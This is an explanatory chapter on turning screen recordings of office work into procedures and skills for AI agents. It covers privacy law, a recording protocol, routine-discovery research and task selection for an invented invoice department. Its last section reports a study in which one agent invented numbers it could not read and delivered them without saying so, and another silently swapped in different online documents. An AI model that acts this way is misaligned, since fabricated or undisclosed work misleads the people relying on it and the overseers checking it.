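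Workers have long withheld knowledge for fear of losing their jobs. Taylor, the advocate of time study, complained of "soldiering", in which workers deliberately kept employers ignorant of how fast they could do a job. He said they did this partly because they expected higher output to put many of them out of work. He was not neutral, since he was arguing for his own system and thought this fear mistaken, but he had no motive to invent resistance to his methods.

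There is less evidence from recordings made for AI agents. According to heise, some Meta employees repeatedly ignored the consent prompt and others disabled the software in their device settings. Their recordings therefore have gaps, which are unlikely to be random. One person may switch the tool off because they object to being replaced and another to protect a medical letter, and nobody can tell from the missing data which reason applied.

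Pressure to work fast also distorts a recording. The pharmacist's employer wanted shorter appointments, so a recording would show a hurried version of her work as the normal one. A clerk who believes that managers will use the recording to time her may skip the phone call about new bank details on the day an analyst is studying the case.

Analysts can use the event log to partly check whether recording changed how people worked, because the log also covers the months before recording began. If clerks in the invented department usually took 14 minutes to settle a price difference but took nine while the recorder was on, either their behaviour changed or the cases were easier. Analysts can also compare the mix of variants before and during recording. This check misses changes in unlogged work, such as phone calls and private spreadsheets.

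### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings of identifiable workers but does not ban screen recording outright. Platformer wrote that European privacy law and worker protections prevented Meta from using such a tool there, which is too broad as a general rule. An employer must have a legal basis, tell people what it collects, take no more than the purpose requires and meet stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health information. Consent is usually a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. Employers therefore tend to rely on a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against workers' rights. Systematic monitoring normally also requires a written risk assessment before it starts.

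Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Paul and Sterling that people wrote their workplace messages to do their jobs, and that feeding the messages into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. She also thought that Meta could breach the GDPR even if it captured European employees' data only indirectly, through their messages to American colleagues. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose", but this does not settle what happens to such data if the tool collects it anyway.

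Meta's method of protecting privacy may have made it harder to comply with the GDPR, which gives people a right to access data about them and, in many circumstances, to have it deleted. Meta said it separated the recordings from information identifying the employee, so it could not look up or delete one person's data. Removing a name from a file also does little for anonymity if the file contains the person's conversations.

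In December 2024 France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring that included taking regular screenshots of employees' computers and counting the minutes without keyboard or mouse activity. The authority pointed out that employees may be working during those minutes, for instance in a meeting or on a phone call. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the case of a web developer whose employer had logged all his keystrokes, taken regular screenshots and dismissed him for doing private work. The court refused to use the recordings as evidence because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a serious breach when it installed the software.

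National law can also give workers a say. Some German companies have a works council, which is an elected body that represents employees. Management at these companies needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This plainly includes screen recorders, regardless of how management intends to use the recordings.

American workers have much less protection. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed four laws on AI at work, but none stops an employer from recording ordinary clicks, keystrokes or screens. The summaries below are based on Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

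| Law | What it requires | Bearing on screen recording |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employers may not discipline or dismiss workers solely on the basis of an automated system; if they rely on one primarily, a human must corroborate the decision | Applies if software uses recordings to judge workers |
| SB 951 | Notices of covered mass layoffs, relocations or closures must include information about AI if automation wholly or substantially caused the displacement | Applies later, if an agent replaces enough people |
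| AB 1883 | Restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data | Could cover webcam software that rates a worker's mood |
| AB 1331 | Generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Little |

The first of these is now law, listed as Chapter 859 of the Statutes of 2026 in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Employers that rely primarily on automated systems for discipline or dismissal will then also have to give workers notices and access to data. In Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's author called it the first such law in the nation. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

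Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. She exaggerates for California, whose general privacy act has covered the employees of larger businesses since 2023 and lets them ask to see, correct or delete their data. But she is right that few rules limit what an employer may record, so the protocol below would go beyond the legal duties of most American employers. A European employer would still need advice on national law.

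### A recording protocol

The invented department could record its invoice work in the following way. The numbers are suggestions and would need adjusting to a real office.

1. Write down the purpose, for example "to draft a procedure for paying supplier invoices". Rule out performance reviews, discipline and the training of general AI models. Tell the clerks what management plans to do with their jobs, including whatever it has not yet decided. If someone later proposes another use, ask the clerks again before allowing it.

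2. Consult the clerks and any works council before installing anything. Show them a sample recording of a manager's computer, so that they can see exactly what the software collects. Let people decline without giving a reason.

3. Limit the capture to the finance and purchasing systems. For email and other programs, store only the time spent there. Use a rolling buffer or recordings that clerks start themselves, and provide a pause button with no time limit. Mark each pause as a gap, so that an analyst does not mistake it for idle time or join the steps on either side.

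4. Redact on the clerk's own computer, before any upload. Replace each sensitive value with a consistent label instead of blacking it out. If the software blacks out every bank account number, an invoice with new account details looks like any other. If it writes "account A" for the number on file and "account B" for the one on the invoice, the analyst can see the change without learning either number. Before starting, type a few invented passwords and medical details into a test recording and search the output for them.

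5. Let each clerk review her recordings before anyone else sees them. She can delete private material, explain a pause and add steps that the software could not capture, such as a phone call. Remove her name only after this review, because she could not find her own recordings otherwise. She may also delete a workaround that she would rather keep quiet. The ban on disciplinary use gives her less reason to, though it only helps if she believes it.

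6. Give access to two named analysts and log every time they open a file. Then try to open the recordings from an ordinary employee's account, and repeat the test after each software update. A test of this kind could have revealed Meta's exposure before an employee came across it. If an outside company stores the recordings or runs the AI model that analyses them, the contract should forbid it to keep or share them.

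7. Set a deletion date before recording begins. The department might delete raw recordings 30 days after the clerks have checked the draft procedure, and after 120 days in any case, so that an unfinished project does not keep them forever. Deletion has to include backups, exported files and copies held by suppliers. The redacted list of steps can stay for as long as the procedure is in use, since someone will need it to find out where a doubtful instruction came from.

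## Turning recordings into tasks and procedures

A screen recording is a long list of clicks and keystrokes with screenshots attached. To turn it into a procedure, an analyst or a program has to work out what each click did, where one task ends and the next begins, and which details will change each time. Researchers first automated this for robotic process automation (RPA) by looking for repeated sequences. Newer systems use language models, which handle messy recordings better but sometimes add steps that nobody took.

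### From clicks to a procedure

The table shows two and a half minutes from an invented recording of a clerk in the invoice department.

| Time | Recorded event | What the clerk did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Click at (412, 230) | Opened invoice 5501 |
| 10:02:40 | Click at (630, 118) | Opened the purchase order for invoice 5501 |
| 10:03:05 | Click at (88, 940) | Switched to email and read a buyer's reply about invoice 5498 |
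| 10:03:50 | Click at (412, 262) | Opened invoice 5498 |
| 10:04:02 | Typed 14 characters | Added the note "price accepted" |
| 10:04:20 | Click at (412, 230) | Went back to invoice 5501 |
| 10:04:41 | Click at (705, 860) | Released the payment for invoice 5501 |

Five stages lead from such a recording to a procedure:

1. Interpret the events. The recorder supplies the first two columns, and someone has to work out the third from screenshots or from the names of buttons and fields.
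2. Segment the recording, which means marking where each run of a task starts and ends. Here a run starts when the clerk opens invoice 5501 and ends when she pays it.
3. Separate interleaved tasks. The email and the note belong to invoice 5498, although they fall in the middle of the other run.
4. Align repetitions. With several runs side by side, the analyst matches the steps that correspond, even if the clerk sometimes opens the order before the invoice.
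5. Generalise the values. "5501" becomes "the invoice number", which the agent will receive as an input.

Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. If the note stays in the run for invoice 5501, the procedure could include a step to write "price accepted" on every invoice before paying it.

### Routine discovery for RPA

Early methods for finding routines needed recordings that were already divided into runs. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, tried to find routines in undivided recordings. In one of their examples, a worker copies students' details from a spreadsheet into a web form. The method first records only where the worker types, not what she types, so entering "Albert Rauf" and entering "Audrey Backer" in the name field count as the same action. It then draws a graph of which action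 follows which, much like the directly-follows graph in process mining. After "Submit" the worker always returns to "New Record", and the method cuts the log at this loop. Finally, it searches for sequences that recur across the segments, even if other actions occur in between.

The researchers tested the method on logs with known answers. It divided nine artificial logs perfectly. It also found the correct number of runs in a log with 50 student records followed by 50 reimbursement requests. But when the researchers interleaved these two jobs, the method found 50 segments instead of 100, because it could not detect where one job stopped and the other started.

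Two employees of the University of Melbourne then recorded themselves processing scholarship applications in their usual way. In one log the method found five variants, which the employee confirmed were correct. One variant dealt with possible duplicates. If a new application matched an existing one, the employee put it on hold and opened a ticket. The method found no correct routine in the other log, where the employee had kept switching between worksheets just to look at them.

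The method can only find sequences that recur, and in these tests a sequence had to occur in at least a tenth of the segments. At that threshold, the invented department's 80 invoices without a purchase order (8% of the total) would not produce a routine of their own, and neither would the six changes of bank details. An analyst can lower the threshold, but then more accidental sequences qualify. Picking the most frequent sequences doesn't help either, because they tend to be fragments. In one artificial log, routines chosen by frequency averaged 1.67 actions, compared with 7.5 when the selection favoured long sequences with few gaps.

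*Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that also assesses whether software could carry out a routine. For each value the worker entered, this version looks for a function that computes it from values she had read earlier. For example, if the spreadsheet contains 11/04/1986 and the form contains 11-04-1986, the function replaces slashes with hyphens. If no function fits, a person has to supply the value.

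The worker also selects the student's status from a list on the form. In the paper's sample, a student living in Germany is "International" and one living in Australia is "Domestic". A rule based on country fits both records, but so does a rule that students born in 1986 are international and those born in 1987 are domestic. More records would soon eliminate the birth-year rule, but they might not show whether the university uses residence or citizenship, since the two usually coincide.

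This test would help the invoice department when a clerk types an amount that appears nowhere earlier in the recording. She must have got it from somewhere else, perhaps a phone call, and the analyst would know to ask where. But the test would miss the call about new bank details, because the new account number is printed on the invoice and the call only confirms it. Every value the clerk enters therefore has a recorded source, and the routine looks fit for automation.

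The cleaning rules are also risky here. Leno and colleagues delete copies that the worker never pasted, entries that she overwrote, and every action that only selects a cell or field. A robot does not need these actions to fill in a form. But if a clerk clicks on the account number on file to compare it with the one on the invoice, the rules delete that click, which is the only recorded sign of her check.

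### Mistakes and variation in the recordings

People make mistakes and vary their habits, and researchers call the resulting variation in recordings noise. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, October 2025) adds noise to the same nine artificial logs by dropping some actions at random and inserting others. The paper's own method cuts a log into runs after each action that a person has marked as final, such as pressing "Submit". It then counts how often each action occurs in each run and groups runs with similar counts.

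In nearly every comparison, the method came closer to the known routines than three earlier methods, including the 2020 one, although its lead on one of the two measures shrank as the noise increased. In a test on a real company log, one version of the 2020 method produced routines, 85% of which matched no run, and another earlier method put all the runs into a single routine.

Marking the final actions correctly takes some knowledge of the work. If the invented department marks only "release payment" as final, an invoice that a clerk puts on hold has no ending, and its steps are grouped with those of the next invoice. Counting actions also discards their order, so a run looks the same whether the clerk pays before or after matching.

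Rare exceptions are hard to see in the counts. A run with one extra step, such as a change of bank details, differs from an ordinary run by one in a single count, so it will probably be grouped with the ordinary runs. K-means, the grouping technique that coped best with noise, puts every run into a group. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, which the researchers also tried, can leave odd runs ungrouped, which is a weakness when those runs are only mistakes but useful when looking for exceptions.

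The company's log contained 13,001 runs, and the researchers used 6,142. They kept only routine types with at least 100 runs and left out runs that users abandoned by closing the window. Leaving out abandoned runs makes sense for learning how a routine normally goes, but a clerk may close a window because something about the invoice looks wrong, and an agent needs to learn from those runs too.

### Task Model Induction

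*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes Task Model Induction, a three-stage method that uses a language model, GPT-5.4, throughout. It needs neither marked endings nor a list of tasks.

In the first stage, the model receives the screenshots from before and after each event (a click or keystroke) and describes what changed. For example, a click at (1900.8, 29.5) becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". The model then groups events into actions that change something, such as an edit to a file, and groups those actions into activities with a single purpose. It reads backwards to find actions, because only later events confirm that the user had finished an edit, and forwards to find activities, because earlier events show when the user took up a new purpose.

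In the second stage, the model sorts the activities into tasks. For each task, it keeps a short summary and a list of related names. In one recording, the same website appeared under one name as a folder of code and under another as a published page, and the list lets the model treat both as one task. At the end, the model reviews all the tasks and merges those with the same objective.

The third stage produces two descriptions of each task. One divides the goal into smaller goals, and the other gives the order of the steps and any repetition. The model then reconciles the two, because the first may break up a loop and the second may merge two goals.

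### How well the method separates tasks

The researchers used 38 recorded sessions from an earlier study that compared how people and AI agents work. Several people had done each of 15 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The recordings total 42.8 hours and average 68 minutes each.

Each session contained only one task, so the researchers made 126 mixtures of sessions. For each mixture, they took between 2 and 15 sessions, cut each into two to four pieces and shuffled the pieces. They scored how well the method separated the tasks using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether the method correctly grouped each pair of activities together or apart. A perfect result scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 0.974, and the score hardly fell when they cut the sessions into more pieces. The estimated number of tasks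 was off by about half a task on average. The most common error was to treat one phase of a task, such as cleaning the data, as a separate task.

This is a large improvement on merging two jobs into one. But every piece in the mixtures contained at least ten activities, while a clerk may turn to another invoice for 20 seconds. The mixtures also never contained two runs of the same task, whereas most of the interleaved work in an invoice department is invoices. These all have the same objective, and the method merges tasks with the same objective. It might keep invoices 5501 and 5498 apart by their numbers, or it might treat them as one task with a loop. The experiment doesn't show which, so a department should try the method on a few mornings of its own recordings.

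### How accurate the steps are

The researchers checked the procedures by having two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether each step described what happened in the recording. They compared Task Model Induction with an existing tool that summarises workflows, and with a single prompt asking GPT-5.4 for the finished result.

| Steps described accurately | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Sonnet 5 |
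|---|---|---|
| Task Model Induction | 74.9% | 87.8% |
| Workflow summary | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Single prompt | 23.4% | 47.8% |

Task Model Induction ranks first with either judge, but its lead over the workflow summary is 45 points with GPT-5.5 and 19 with Claude Sonnet 5, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. Two people also scored samples from 20 of the sessions. They agreed on 85% of their yes-or-no judgements, and both models' scores fell within the range of the two people's. When the researchers repeated the whole process three times, the average was 69.1% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 90.1% with Claude Sonnet 5.

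Even at 87.8%, about one step in eight is wrong. Some of the errors are inventions, and by GPT-5.5's count, 24% of the steps contained something that was not in the recording. A missing step may be noticed when an agent gets stuck, but an invented step can seem plausible, and a reviewer who knows the job only from the written procedure has no reason to doubt it.

The method did worse where people corrected mistakes, which happened in 89% of the sessions. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the share of steps described accurately fell from 79.9% in stretches without detours to 66.7% in stretches with corrections. The share of steps containing an invented detail rose from 18% to 36%. Searching around was almost as common as correcting mistakes and lowered accuracy to the same level. The method also had trouble finding where a correction started and ended.

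Errors in the overall structure spread to the levels below. When the method misjudged the scope of a goal, 83% of the smaller goals beneath it also failed the checks, compared with 24% elsewhere. A reviewer should therefore read a draft's main headings before its individual steps.

### Why the procedure contains no choices

A programmer can write any procedure with three constructions: doing steps in order, repeating steps, and choosing between steps. Jiang and colleagues use only the first two, because a recording shows the option the person chose but seldom the alternatives or the moment of decision.

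Suppose a clerk in the invented department records herself processing an invoice whose price differs from the order. She matches the documents, asks the buyer and pays. The recording doesn't show that she asked the buyer because of the price, so a procedure that copies her steps would send all 1,000 invoices to a buyer. If she recorded one of the 720 ordinary invoices instead, the copied procedure would never involve the buyer.

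An analyst with both recordings can see that asking the buyer is optional, which the inductive miner's output also showed from the event log. The recordings don't show what determines whether the clerk asks. The two invoices may differ in price, supplier, amount and day of the week, and any of these could be the reason. A language model will probably guess the price, because its training data contains a lot about invoices. It is less likely to guess a local rule, such as the department ignoring differences below €20. The analyst can find out by asking the clerk, which takes a minute.

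Repetition is easier to see, but it also involves a condition. The method writes "for each" when a pattern occurs at least twice with different items, such as setting up an account for one user and then another. It writes "while" when someone repeats an action until something is true, as when a programmer keeps changing a website until it passes a test. The result that ends such a loop is not necessarily what the person was aiming for. If a clerk mistypes an account number twice and the system accepts her third attempt, a procedure could record this as "edit the account number until the system accepts it". She meant to copy the number correctly, but an agent following that procedure could try different numbers until one was accepted.

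### Whether the procedures help an agent

An accurate description can still be of little use to an agent, so Jiang and colleagues turned their results into skills. For each of 20 families of similar tasks, they derived a procedure from one successful demonstration and had OpenAI's Codex write a skill from that procedure. GPT-5-mini then attempted other tasks in the same family.

| What the agent had | Tasks completed correctly |
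|---|---|
| Skill from Task Model Induction | 18.57% |
| Skill from a workflow summary | 14.29% |
| Skill written by experts | 10.00% |
| No skill | 8.57% |

The 30% improvement reported in the abstract is the relative difference between the top two rows. The gap is 4.28 percentage points, and the agent still failed more than four times out of five. The percentages would fit 13, 10, 7 and 6 successes in 70 tasks, which would make the lead three tasks.

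The experts' skills did badly even though they scored 93.59% for covering the necessary content. They might have worked better with a more capable agent. GPT-5-mini is a small model, well behind those of late 2026. A stronger model would complete more tasks with any of these skills, and the ranking could change.

Liao's Work2Skill, from October 2026, obtained larger gains under easier conditions. It starts from 350 human demonstrations, most only a minute or two long. Reviewers had already discarded any that left out important steps or ended in the wrong state. An agent reads the record of actions, looks at screenshots, and opens parts of the video when something is unclear. For instance, it can identify a button from the frame in which someone clicked it, then look at a later frame to see what the click did. It can also return to the recording while writing the skill. It is instructed to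 replace particular values with descriptions and to keep the order of dependent steps, the stopping conditions and the completion checks. If the recording leaves a question open, the agent should write a check or state the limitation.

On the same 64 office and everyday tasks that people had demonstrated, GPT-5.5 fully completed 15 without a skill and 31 with one. Liao then altered each task, for example by changing the destination, date and seat preference of a flight booking, and reused the old skills. GPT-5.5 completed 24 of the altered tasks without a skill and 30 with one. The smaller gain suggests that part of the original improvement came from having seen the exact task, but the other models don't show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 gained five tasks on the originals and six on the altered versions.

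One demonstration was of a restaurant booking for ten people with three fallback restaurants. The skill included instructions to recheck fields that might reset when the agent changed pages, and to leave the final confirmation until it had dealt with the fallbacks. Using the skill, GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements. With guidance from either of two competing methods, it made the main booking but left other parts unfinished.

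In Work2Skill, removing the keystroke log and the keystroke labels on the screenshots reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 48.44% to 26.56%, close to its level without a skill. A department that redacts keystrokes to protect its clerks' privacy may therefore get worse procedures. Field names and consistent labels for redacted values might recover some of the loss, but Liao did not test this, and Jiang and colleagues leave the effect of redaction to future work.

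Work2Skill never runs a skill while writing it. A final check confirms that the file has the right format and that the agent has read the task and its own draft. A skill can pass this check and still be wrong, so someone has to test whether it works and whether it has unwanted side effects.

### Guiding an agent during the run

A skill gives the agent all its instructions at the start. *UI-Mate* (Ding, Dou and colleagues, 2026), which Tencent published in August 2026, describes software that supplies them in stages. The software divides a demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a condition that shows when it is complete. During the run, the agent sees a checklist of all the subtasks but detailed steps only for the current one. When the screen meets the condition, the agent reports the subtask complete and receives the next set of steps. The researchers found that an agent given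 the whole demonstration at once could lose its place and follow steps from a later stage.

The steps contain no screen coordinates, and the agent should trust the live screen if it conflicts with the demonstration. To teach the agent to do this, the researchers included training examples in which the demonstration partly disagreed with the screen or was unrelated to it. They also left small steps out of the demonstrations during training, so that the agent could not succeed by copying them.

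In the main test, UI-Mate attempted 33 office tasks three times each, both with and without a demonstration. It fully completed 17 of 99 runs without a demonstration and 35 of 99 with one. Average progress through the tasks rose from 67.85% to 81.14%. The average run also grew from 173 to 216 steps, because the unaided agent had often stopped before finishing.

These demonstrations came from a stronger agent doing the same task. Human annotators then completed the unfinished parts and cut the stretches where the agent recovered from errors. The results were far from ordinary recordings of people at work. This editing is sensible for a guide, but it removes examples of what to do when something goes wrong, and Jiang and colleagues found error correction in nearly nine out of ten human sessions.

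Ding and colleagues say their result does not show transfer to different tasks. They have human demonstrations of related tasks for 45 target tasks but have not published overall results for them. In a pilot with ten, the demonstrations helped on balance after the researchers repeated the demonstrated part to match the number of items in the new task, but performance was unstable. If a clerk demonstrates how to process a two-line invoice, the agent may therefore have trouble with a seven-line one.

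The three tests answer different questions, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

| | Task Model Induction | Work2Skill | UI-Mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One successful run | Screened human run | Edited run by a stronger agent |
| Guidance | A skill | A skill | Checklist and current subtask |
| Tasks in the test | Others in the same family | The same, then altered versions | The same |
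| Agent | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.5 | UI-Mate-27B |
| Success without guidance | 8.57% | 23.44%, altered 37.50% | 17.17% |
| Success with guidance | 18.57% | 48.44%, altered 46.88% | 35.35% |

An invoice department needs a procedure that works on invoices that weren't in the demonstrations. The closest tests to this are those on altered tasks and on other tasks in the same family, and the agent failed more often than it succeeded in both.

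Demonstrations can still prevent particular mistakes. In one of UI-Mate's tasks, the agent had to choose which bullet a game character fires. Without a demonstration, it changed one copy of the character in one level instead of the template for all copies. The two screens look nearly the same, and a demonstration of someone opening the template was enough to correct the mistake. A similar mistake is possible in accounting software, where an agent can change the bank account for one payment or for every future payment to a supplier.

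Demonstrations can also make an agent perform worse. The researchers tested UI-Mate on 30 tasks they had chosen because it failed them unaided. With demonstrations, its average score rose from 40.27% to 65.75%, but its scores fell on four tasks. The researchers suspect that the agent misapplied the demonstrations or that they conflicted with what was on the screen.

### Learning from one demonstration

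A single recording does not show which values are fixed and which are inputs. If a clerk selects "EUR" and enters cost centre 4100, each value might apply to every invoice, only to this supplier or only to this purchase. A language model can make a reasonable guess about the currency, but it has little basis for guessing about the cost centre, which depends on how the department organises its accounts.

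Recording more ordinary cases can still miss uncommon variants. Suppose 95% of the invented department's invoices are in euros. The chance that five randomly chosen recordings are all in euros is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If they are, a draft with the step "select EUR" would look well supported. Deliberately recording one invoice in dollars would reveal the error. The department could go through the inputs and the known variants in its event log, and ask for recordings that differ in each.

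### Reviewing a draft skill

OpenAI's Record and Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill both work from a single recording, so their users have to check which values the draft treats as fixed. Liao cites both products but left them out of the comparison, so the scores for Work2Skill do not apply to them.

UI-Mate's own app lets the user correct the text it generates from a recording before an agent relies on it. The app saves the video and raw input, takes a screenshot at each action and another after it, and has a model describe each action and group the steps into subtasks. It stores the user's edits separately from the model's output, so neither overwrites the other. This could prevent the problem Nakayama and colleagues found, in which regenerating a skill wiped out people's corrections.

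In the invented department, a review of a draft made from one recording might lead to these changes:

| Draft instruction | What the recording leaves open | Instruction after review |
|---|---|---|
| Select "EUR" | Whether the currency varies | Select the currency printed on the invoice |
| Click "Release payment" | What the clerk compared first | Release the payment only if order, delivery and invoice agree; otherwise pass the invoice to a clerk |
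| Enter the account number from the invoice | That the clerk phoned the supplier | Never change an account number; pass the invoice to a clerk, who phones the supplier on the number already on file |
| Repeat until the system accepts the entry | Why the system refused it | Stop at the first refusal and report the message |

The clerk who made the recording should do this review with a colleague, because she knows what she meant and can easily overlook a missing step. A colleague who handles different suppliers is more likely to ask what happens when the invoice is in dollars.

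## Choosing which tasks to give to an agent

A department can derive a procedure from almost any work it records, but it should not hand all of that work to an agent. A good task for an agent takes up a lot of staff time, changes little from month to month and does limited damage when it goes wrong. Recordings give good figures for the time a task takes, but the department needs other sources to find out how much damage an error would do.

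### Selection criteria

| Criterion | How to measure it | What favours an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Count the cases in the event log over several months | Many cases |
| Time per case | Time the active work in screen recordings | Many minutes of work per case |
| Stability | Compare the steps, screens and rules from one quarter to the next | Few changes |
| Variety of cases | Count the variants and the share of cases that the common ones cover | Few variants, or unusual cases that are easy to recognise on arrival |
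| Clarity of success | Give two clerks the same 20 finished cases and see whether they agree on which are correct | Close agreement |
| Reversibility | Undo the action in a test system and note what remains | A quick and complete reversal |
| Cost of an error | Look up past refunds and corrections, and ask finance staff for the worst case | A small loss with a firm upper limit |
| Access needed | List every permission the task requires and everything else it allows | Few permissions, all narrow |

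Time per case is hard to measure because the gap between two entries in an event log includes waiting, and even a screen recording contains interruptions. In the invented recording of invoice 5501, the clerk spent half of the two and a half minutes on a different invoice.

When judging a task's variety, whether anyone can spot an unusual case in time matters more than the number of variants. The department can identify the 720 ordinary invoices from the event log only after clerks have finished with them, so a person or a program has to work out whether each invoice is ordinary when it arrives. The department also has to estimate separately how many kinds of exception are missing from the log.

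Whether a mistake can be undone and how much harm it could do are separate criteria. An email that quotes the wrong price can't be unsent, but it may do no harm. Paying an honest supplier €200,000 twice is a large error, but the supplier will probably return the money.

Access is easy to overlook because the clerks already have it. If the role that lets them release payments also lets them edit supplier records, an agent with that role could change a supplier's bank account even if its procedure never mentions one. Singapore's government treats access as part of the choice of task. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says the government advises selecting appropriate uses and limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. A law firm's summary, CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, lists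 access to sensitive data or external systems among the factors that determine whether a use is suitable. Removing one permission can therefore make an unsuitable task reasonable to give to an agent.

A department would do better to first rule out tasks where an error could cause large or irreversible losses, and then rank the rest by the time they take. If it instead scores each criterion and adds up the points, a task's high volume can offset the risk of a ruinous error.

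### Why frequency says little about risk

UiPath, which sells automation software, once offered a tool that recorded employees and suggested tasks to automate. According to UiPath's *Unassisted Task Mining*, the tool looked for tasks that people repeated often. The company deprecated it and scheduled its removal for 1 December 2025.

UiPath's current product leaves the choice of task to people. According to UiPath's *Guía del usuario de Task Mining*, the product starts from a task that an analyst or an expert in the work has already picked. The software merges several recordings of that task into one graph and reports the variants and the time each action takes. It does not discover unknown tasks, rank candidates or recommend one. The analyst has to review the graph, estimate the benefit and submit the task for further assessment. UiPath's examples of what to estimate are time savings, frequency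 and complexity, so an analyst who estimates only those will not have considered the consequences of a mistake.

The following figures for the invented department show the problem.

| Work | Invoices a month | Minutes each | Hours a month | A serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 720 | 6 | 72 | Paying the wrong amount |
| Price differences | 150 | 14 | 35 | Paying a price the buyer never accepted |
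| No purchase order | 80 | 12 | 16 | Paying for goods nobody ordered |
| New bank details | 6 | 15 | 1.5 | Paying a fraudster |

The changes of bank details rank last by hours, and nobody would choose to automate them on their own. The danger is that an agent will be given them as part of a larger task. If a manager chooses "process supplier invoices", the agent gets all 1,000 invoices, including the six with changes of bank details.

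Analysts can't correct this ranking from recordings, because the harm from a mistake usually appears later and somewhere else. A clerk may use the same form and about as many clicks to change a supplier's phone number as to change its bank account. A wrong phone number wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, but a wrong bank account can lose the whole payment. An analyst can find some past mistakes in the event log, where they appear as reversed payments and credit notes. The worst case may never have happened, so the analyst also has to ask finance staff or auditors what it would be.

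### The net value of 720 ordinary invoices

The net saving is the time clerks spend now minus the time they will spend reviewing the agent's work, handling the cases it hands back and fixing its mistakes. The invented figures below are for the 720 ordinary invoices.

| Item | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks' work today | 720 × 6 minutes | 72.0 |
| Review | 720 × 1 minute | −12.0 |
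| A tenth of the invoices handed back | 72 × 6 minutes | −7.2 |
| Wrong payments, at an error rate of 1% | 7.2 × 3 hours | −21.6 |
| Net saving | | 31.2 |

The error rate *e* here is the share of the 720 invoices that end in a wrong payment despite the review. The net saving is 52.8 − 2,160*e* hours, which falls to zero when *e* is about 2.4%, or between 17 and 18 wrong payments a month. An agent that pays 97.5% of the invoices correctly would therefore lose the department more time than it saves.

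The saving also depends heavily on how long the review takes. If it takes three minutes per invoice instead of one, the saving at a 1% error rate drops from 31.2 hours to 7.2. A quicker review saves time but lets more errors through, so a department needs to track both the time saved and the errors missed.

Clerks make mistakes too. If they now pay 0.5% of these invoices wrongly, the department already spends 10.8 hours a month on repairs. If we count only the errors the agent makes beyond that rate, it saves 42 hours a month, and the break-even rate rises to about 2.9%. But the calculation leaves out the work of writing and maintaining the procedure, and the cost of running the model. At €40 an hour, the original 31.2 hours are worth €1,248 a month. If the model cost €1 per invoice, running it would cost more than half that amount.

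An average of three hours per error also doesn't show the risk of one very large loss. Suppose the agent pays €30,000 to a fraudster and the department can't recover the money. That payment would cancel the savings from about 17,300 invoices, which take 24 months to process. The department would only break even if such a loss happened once in that time, so several months without one would be weak evidence that the agent saves money overall.

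Capping the loss is easier than measuring how likely it is. The department could stop the agent from editing supplier records and from releasing any payment above €2,000. If a fifth of the ordinary invoices exceed that limit and stay with the clerks, the saving falls from 31.2 hours to about 25. A single fraudulent payment would then cost about two months of savings instead of two years.

### How agents and people do the same tasks

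*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) directly compares people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The 48 experienced freelancers hired for the study, three per task, could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agent set-ups attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with two models. Programs checked the results at several points in each task.

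The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers, but they failed more often. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. The cost figures include failed attempts and leave out the time someone would need to find the failures, so a correct result costs more than these figures.

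People and agents mostly took the same broad steps in the same order but carried them out differently. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even slides and logos, whereas many of the freelancers worked in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. Someone who edits a spreadsheet by hand sees and checks each change as she makes it, but a program can fill the whole sheet at once, and then somebody has to check it separately.

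Some of the agents' faults would be serious in an invoice department. An agent asked to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet could not read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. In another task, an agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it searched for the reports online and used different files. These reports were public, so the search may only have wasted time, but with a private supplier contract, an agent could easily end up using the wrong document. Wang and colleagues also found calculation errors from misread instructions. An invented amount looks the same as a real one, so the reviewer has to compare it with the original bill, which may take longer than the one minute allowed above.

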